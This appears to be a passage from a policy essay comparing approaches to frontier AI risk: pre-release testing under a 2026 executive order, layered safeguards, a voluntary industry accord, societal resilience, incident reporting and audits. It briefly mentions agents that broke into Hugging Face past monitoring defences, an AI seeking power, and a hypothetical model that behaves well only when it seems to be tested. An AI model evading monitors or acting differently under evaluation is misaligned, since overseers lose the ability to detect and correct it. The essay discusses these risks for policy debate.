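On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that lets the American government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before their release, if the developer agrees. Fortune (2026) reports that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken the country's technological lead. If even a voluntary delay of a month raised this concern, the government would be unlikely to accept the much longer pause that Bostrom's model sometimes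 recommends.

### Building with safeguards

Shah and colleagues, who include Shane Legg, plan for systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They want to prevent misuse by protecting models from theft, restricting who can use dangerous capabilities and watching for suspicious requests.

They propose two lines of defence against misalignment. First, developers should try to train a model to have the right goals, using AI systems to help people judge work that is too difficult to check unaided. Second, developers should assume that this training may have failed, so they should limit what the model can access and monitor what it does. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got past defences of this second kind, which is a good reason to have several layers.

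The plan assumes that what AI can do with a given amount of computing and research won't make a large, sudden jump. If that is right, safeguards that work on one generation of AI are a reasonable guide to what will work on the next. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this for the first system that could take over, because no earlier system would have had a real chance of succeeding. Shah and colleagues accept that progress could still be fast, since AI may speed up research and fit many small steps into a short time. They therefore want AI to help with safety research too, which could keep that research from falling behind if the systems doing it are trustworthy.

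The Accord deals more with management than with technical methods. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed it on the day of the naming order. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and board scrutiny. None of this is legally binding, as Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

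That is harsh, but a company's promise to police itself is least reliable when a competitor gains by breaking the same promise. Defenders of the Accord can reply that it gives outsiders something definite to check, and Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering whether to make it binding. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, a month before the 31 January deadline for setting minimum standards for internal controls.

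### Resilience

Kapoor and colleagues put less weight on what happens inside AI companies. Since some developer will probably release a dangerous model or lose control of one, they want the rest of society to be harder to hurt. This could mean fixing software faster, protecting power grids and detecting new diseases early. Altman's principles also include resilience. He wants defences that work against any pathogen, and wants to use AI to secure open-source software before attackers exploit its flaws.

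Resilience helps least in the disasters that most worry Yudkowsky and Soares. Society can recover from a cyberattack but not from extinction, and a superintelligence might find weaknesses that nobody had thought to protect. The best answer is that systems will probably become dangerous before they become unstoppable. An AI seeking power would need computers, money and perhaps laboratory supplies, all of which people can guard. This argument is convincing for systems somewhat more capable than people, but much less so for systems far more capable. Resilience is the easiest of the four programmes to justify to a sceptic, because hospitals would benefit from better security even if nobody ever built AGI.

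### What the camps can share

Supporters of all four programmes have reason to want companies to report serious incidents. Those who want a ban need evidence of danger, and those who want a national lead need to know whether a model has carried out an attack or been leaked to a foreign power. Developers can learn from one another's failures, and people who run hospitals or power stations need to know what to defend against. The European Union's AI Act already requires such reports for models with systemic risk. A California law passed in September 2025 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

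Testing before release also has wide support. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls the June order the Trump administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI. The same administration fought state regulation, citing the AI race, but it could support testing because a government that hopes to use AI for defence also wants to know what harm the models could do to it. Kapoor and colleagues want regular tests of whether AI can do AI research because the results would show whether their own expectations were wrong.

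The details of outside audits are harder to agree on. If a company hires and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason not to upset it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the ratings turned out to be far too generous. An auditor chosen by a regulator would be more independent, but companies would have to show their most valuable secrets to someone they hadn't picked. People also disagree about how much of an audit to publish, since a full description of a weakness can help attackers as well as defenders.

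Agreement mostly ends at what happens when a model fails. The June order disclaims any authority to require a licence or permission before a company develops or releases a model, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Officials could therefore spend a month studying a model, conclude that it is dangerous, and have no power under that order to stop its release.

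Suppose an auditor finds that a new model behaves well only when its inputs look like a test. A supporter of prohibition would want to halt the model and everything more capable. Shah and colleagues would probably want the developer to hold it back until other safeguards could contain it. An official most concerned with the national lead would ask how soon a rival would have something similar, and might release the model with a warning. Kapoor and colleagues would want the people most exposed to the model to learn of the finding quickly. All of them would welcome the audit, but they would disagree about whether the auditor, the company or the government should make the final decision.
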